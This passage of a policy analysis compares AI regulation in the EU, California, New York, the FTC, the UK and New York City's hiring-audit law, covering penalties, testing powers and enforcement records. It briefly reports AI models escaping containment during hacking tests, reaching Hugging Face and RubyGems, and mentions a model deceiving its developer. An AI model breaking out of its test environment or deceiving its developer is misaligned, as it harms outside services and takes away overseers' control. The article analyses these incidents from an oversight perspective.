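Parts of the Act fit the Commission's reading. According to the European Commission, a developer has to report a model once it knows that the model will count among the most advanced, which can happen well before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase was written for deliberate trials and fits an accident poorly. The virus analogy explains why somebody ought to be responsible, but it does not show that this law makes the AI Office the enforcer.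 If a court accepts Scannell's view, the Commission could have extensive access to released models but little authority over the stage at which these incidents happened.

Reporting duties are uncertain for the same reason. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

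### American states and the FTC

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires publishing and reporting. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

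SB 53 affects behaviour indirectly, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, the area in dispute in Europe. But the developer writes the standard it must meet, as Facebook did when it described its own privacy controls to PwC, so a cautious developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less.

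The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to face it. A model trained with less computing power than the threshold falls outside the definition, however capable it is. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore have to qualify on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

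New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have regulated developers' behaviour by prohibiting them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

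The FTC has no AI statute, but its power over unfair and deceptive practices covers AI companies. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can use this power to change companies' behaviour, as it did when it barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance. It can also treat a false safety claim as deception, so the plans that companies publish under state laws could give it more promises to enforce.

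The FTC is now investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents. The inquiry may end without any order or fine. An AI agent's attack on another business would have to harm consumers to count as unfair, for example by exposing their data. After the FTC's defeat against LabMD, any order would also need to be specific. An order to "test AI agents safely" would probably fail in court, but one to keep agents off the internet during hacking tests until an outside expert had approved the containment would have a better chance.

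### The UK

The UK has no dedicated AI statute, so each regulator applies existing law to AI within its own field. The Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, and Ofcom covers online safety. Many of the duties they enforce concern behaviour. For example, a platform has to protect its users from illegal content, not just publish a policy about it.

Ofcom can run its own tests, impose fines and add a daily penalty. With a court's approval, it can also require payment companies to stop serving a site or internet providers to block it. But its powers don't cover every chatbot, because some standalone ones fall outside the Online Safety Act, as the Grok case showed.

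The government's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has the expertise to find dangerous faults, but it relies on developers for access and cannot order them to repair anything.

### What happened to New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a law specific to AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool.

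The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 that American employment regulators commonly treat as a warning sign. But the law sets no passing score. An employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool, though it might be sued for discrimination under other laws.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no automated hiring tool, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, which leaves each employer to decide whether its own software counts. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

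The city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had little more success. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same 32, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

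Complaints were a poor way to find violations because applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, as the comptroller noted in a statement reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that ignored both the notice and audit duties was therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that told candidates about the tool but published no audit.

The fines look inadequate once the chance of paying them is considered. AI Audits USA reports fines of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day after that, or at most about $546,500 for a tool used daily for a year. If the agency notices one violation in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000, and only for employers it chooses to review. The 17 cases were potential violations, so the true detection rate may have been higher.

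The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The record so far is a warning for California and New York State, whose laws also begin by requiring documents. Those laws have an advantage, since they cover a handful of famous companies and an official can easily notice when one has published nothing. It is much harder to see from outside whether a company follows its published plan.

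### Comparing the powers

| Regime | Precise duty | Own testing | Penalty that grows | Usable market restriction | Reach over the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | For documents, less so for reducing risk | Yes, including access to weights | No clear power | Yes, from partial limits to a recall | Firms that offer models in the EU; testing before release is in dispute |
| EU rules for products | For bans and labels | Yes | Up to 5% of daily turnover per day | Yes | Firms that offer products in the EU |
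| California's SB 53 | For publishing; the firm sets its own safety standard | No | No | No | Good, since many leading developers are based there |
| New York's RAISE Act | For publishing and reporting | No | Only a higher maximum for repeat violations | No | Large developers whose models are available in the state |
| FTC | Only once a firm is under an order | Can use products and demand documents | After an order, up to $53,088 a day per violation | Through a settlement or a court | Strong over American firms |
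| UK, Online Safety Act | For some duties, such as age checks for pornography | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a court's approval | Services with UK users, but not every chatbot |
| New York City's hiring law | Yes, though scope is unclear | Mostly checks whether audits and notices exist | Up to $1,500 a day | No | Employers hiring in the city |

The EU's product rules are the strongest on paper, but the table shows only legal powers, and the AI Office has not yet publicly used most of them. The Commission will find restrictions on models easier to use if they are partial. For instance, it could stop a developer from taking on new business customers but leave existing services running, much as the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth without closing the bank. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests limiting a model's internet access until the developer has dealt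 with a safety problem. He also warns in Soares's article that a company can shut down the restricted model and switch to another. An order that names a practice, such as running hacking tests without proper containment, would still apply after the switch.

### Will regulators use these powers?

One reason for doubt is staffing. In the spring, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The office has to supervise some of the richest companies in the world. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the office has the legal tools it needs but requires more resources and political backing. Dramatic incidents could also take up the staff's time. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Euronews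 (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights.

Political pressure is another reason. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If the Commission fears tariffs, it might settle for prolonged talks. The AI Office already describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" in a European Commission explanation of the new powers, and says it may escalate if they are not sufficient.

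That is how an enforcement pyramid is supposed to work, and formal powers can strengthen the talks even when the regulator doesn't use them. Before August, the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed in June. A developer that refuses such a request now risks a fine for the refusal alone. The powers are only four months old, but if a regulator never escalates, firms will eventually learn that it won't, as the Dutch web shops may have learned from a letter that was never enforced.

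The opposite worry is that regulators will use the powers too eagerly and hold back useful work. Companies might release products later in Europe or not at all, and small developers may struggle with costs that large ones barely notice. EU lawmakers responded to this concern by postponing the main high-risk rules by 16 months. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also extended tailored limits on penalties to firms with fewer than 750 employees and modest turnover. The postponement leaves people who apply for jobs or school places in the meantime without the rules' protection.

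Safety testing raises a harder version of this objection. Developers use realistic tests to find out whether a model will attack outsiders. If an accident during such a test can bring a fine of 3% of turnover, a developer may run fewer tests, or easier ones. The Commission could reduce this risk by penalising poor containment but not the testing itself, which is roughly what its official told Euronews it intends to do. Developers would still have to trust the Commission to distinguish bad luck from carelessness.

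Firms may also become less willing to admit what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their summer incidents publicly, and both now face investigation. Soares reports that OpenAI did not submit a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. That happened before the Commission could issue fines, so it may never lead to one. For later incidents, the Commission can preserve the incentive to disclose by fining firms substantially more for incidents they conceal than for those they report promptly.
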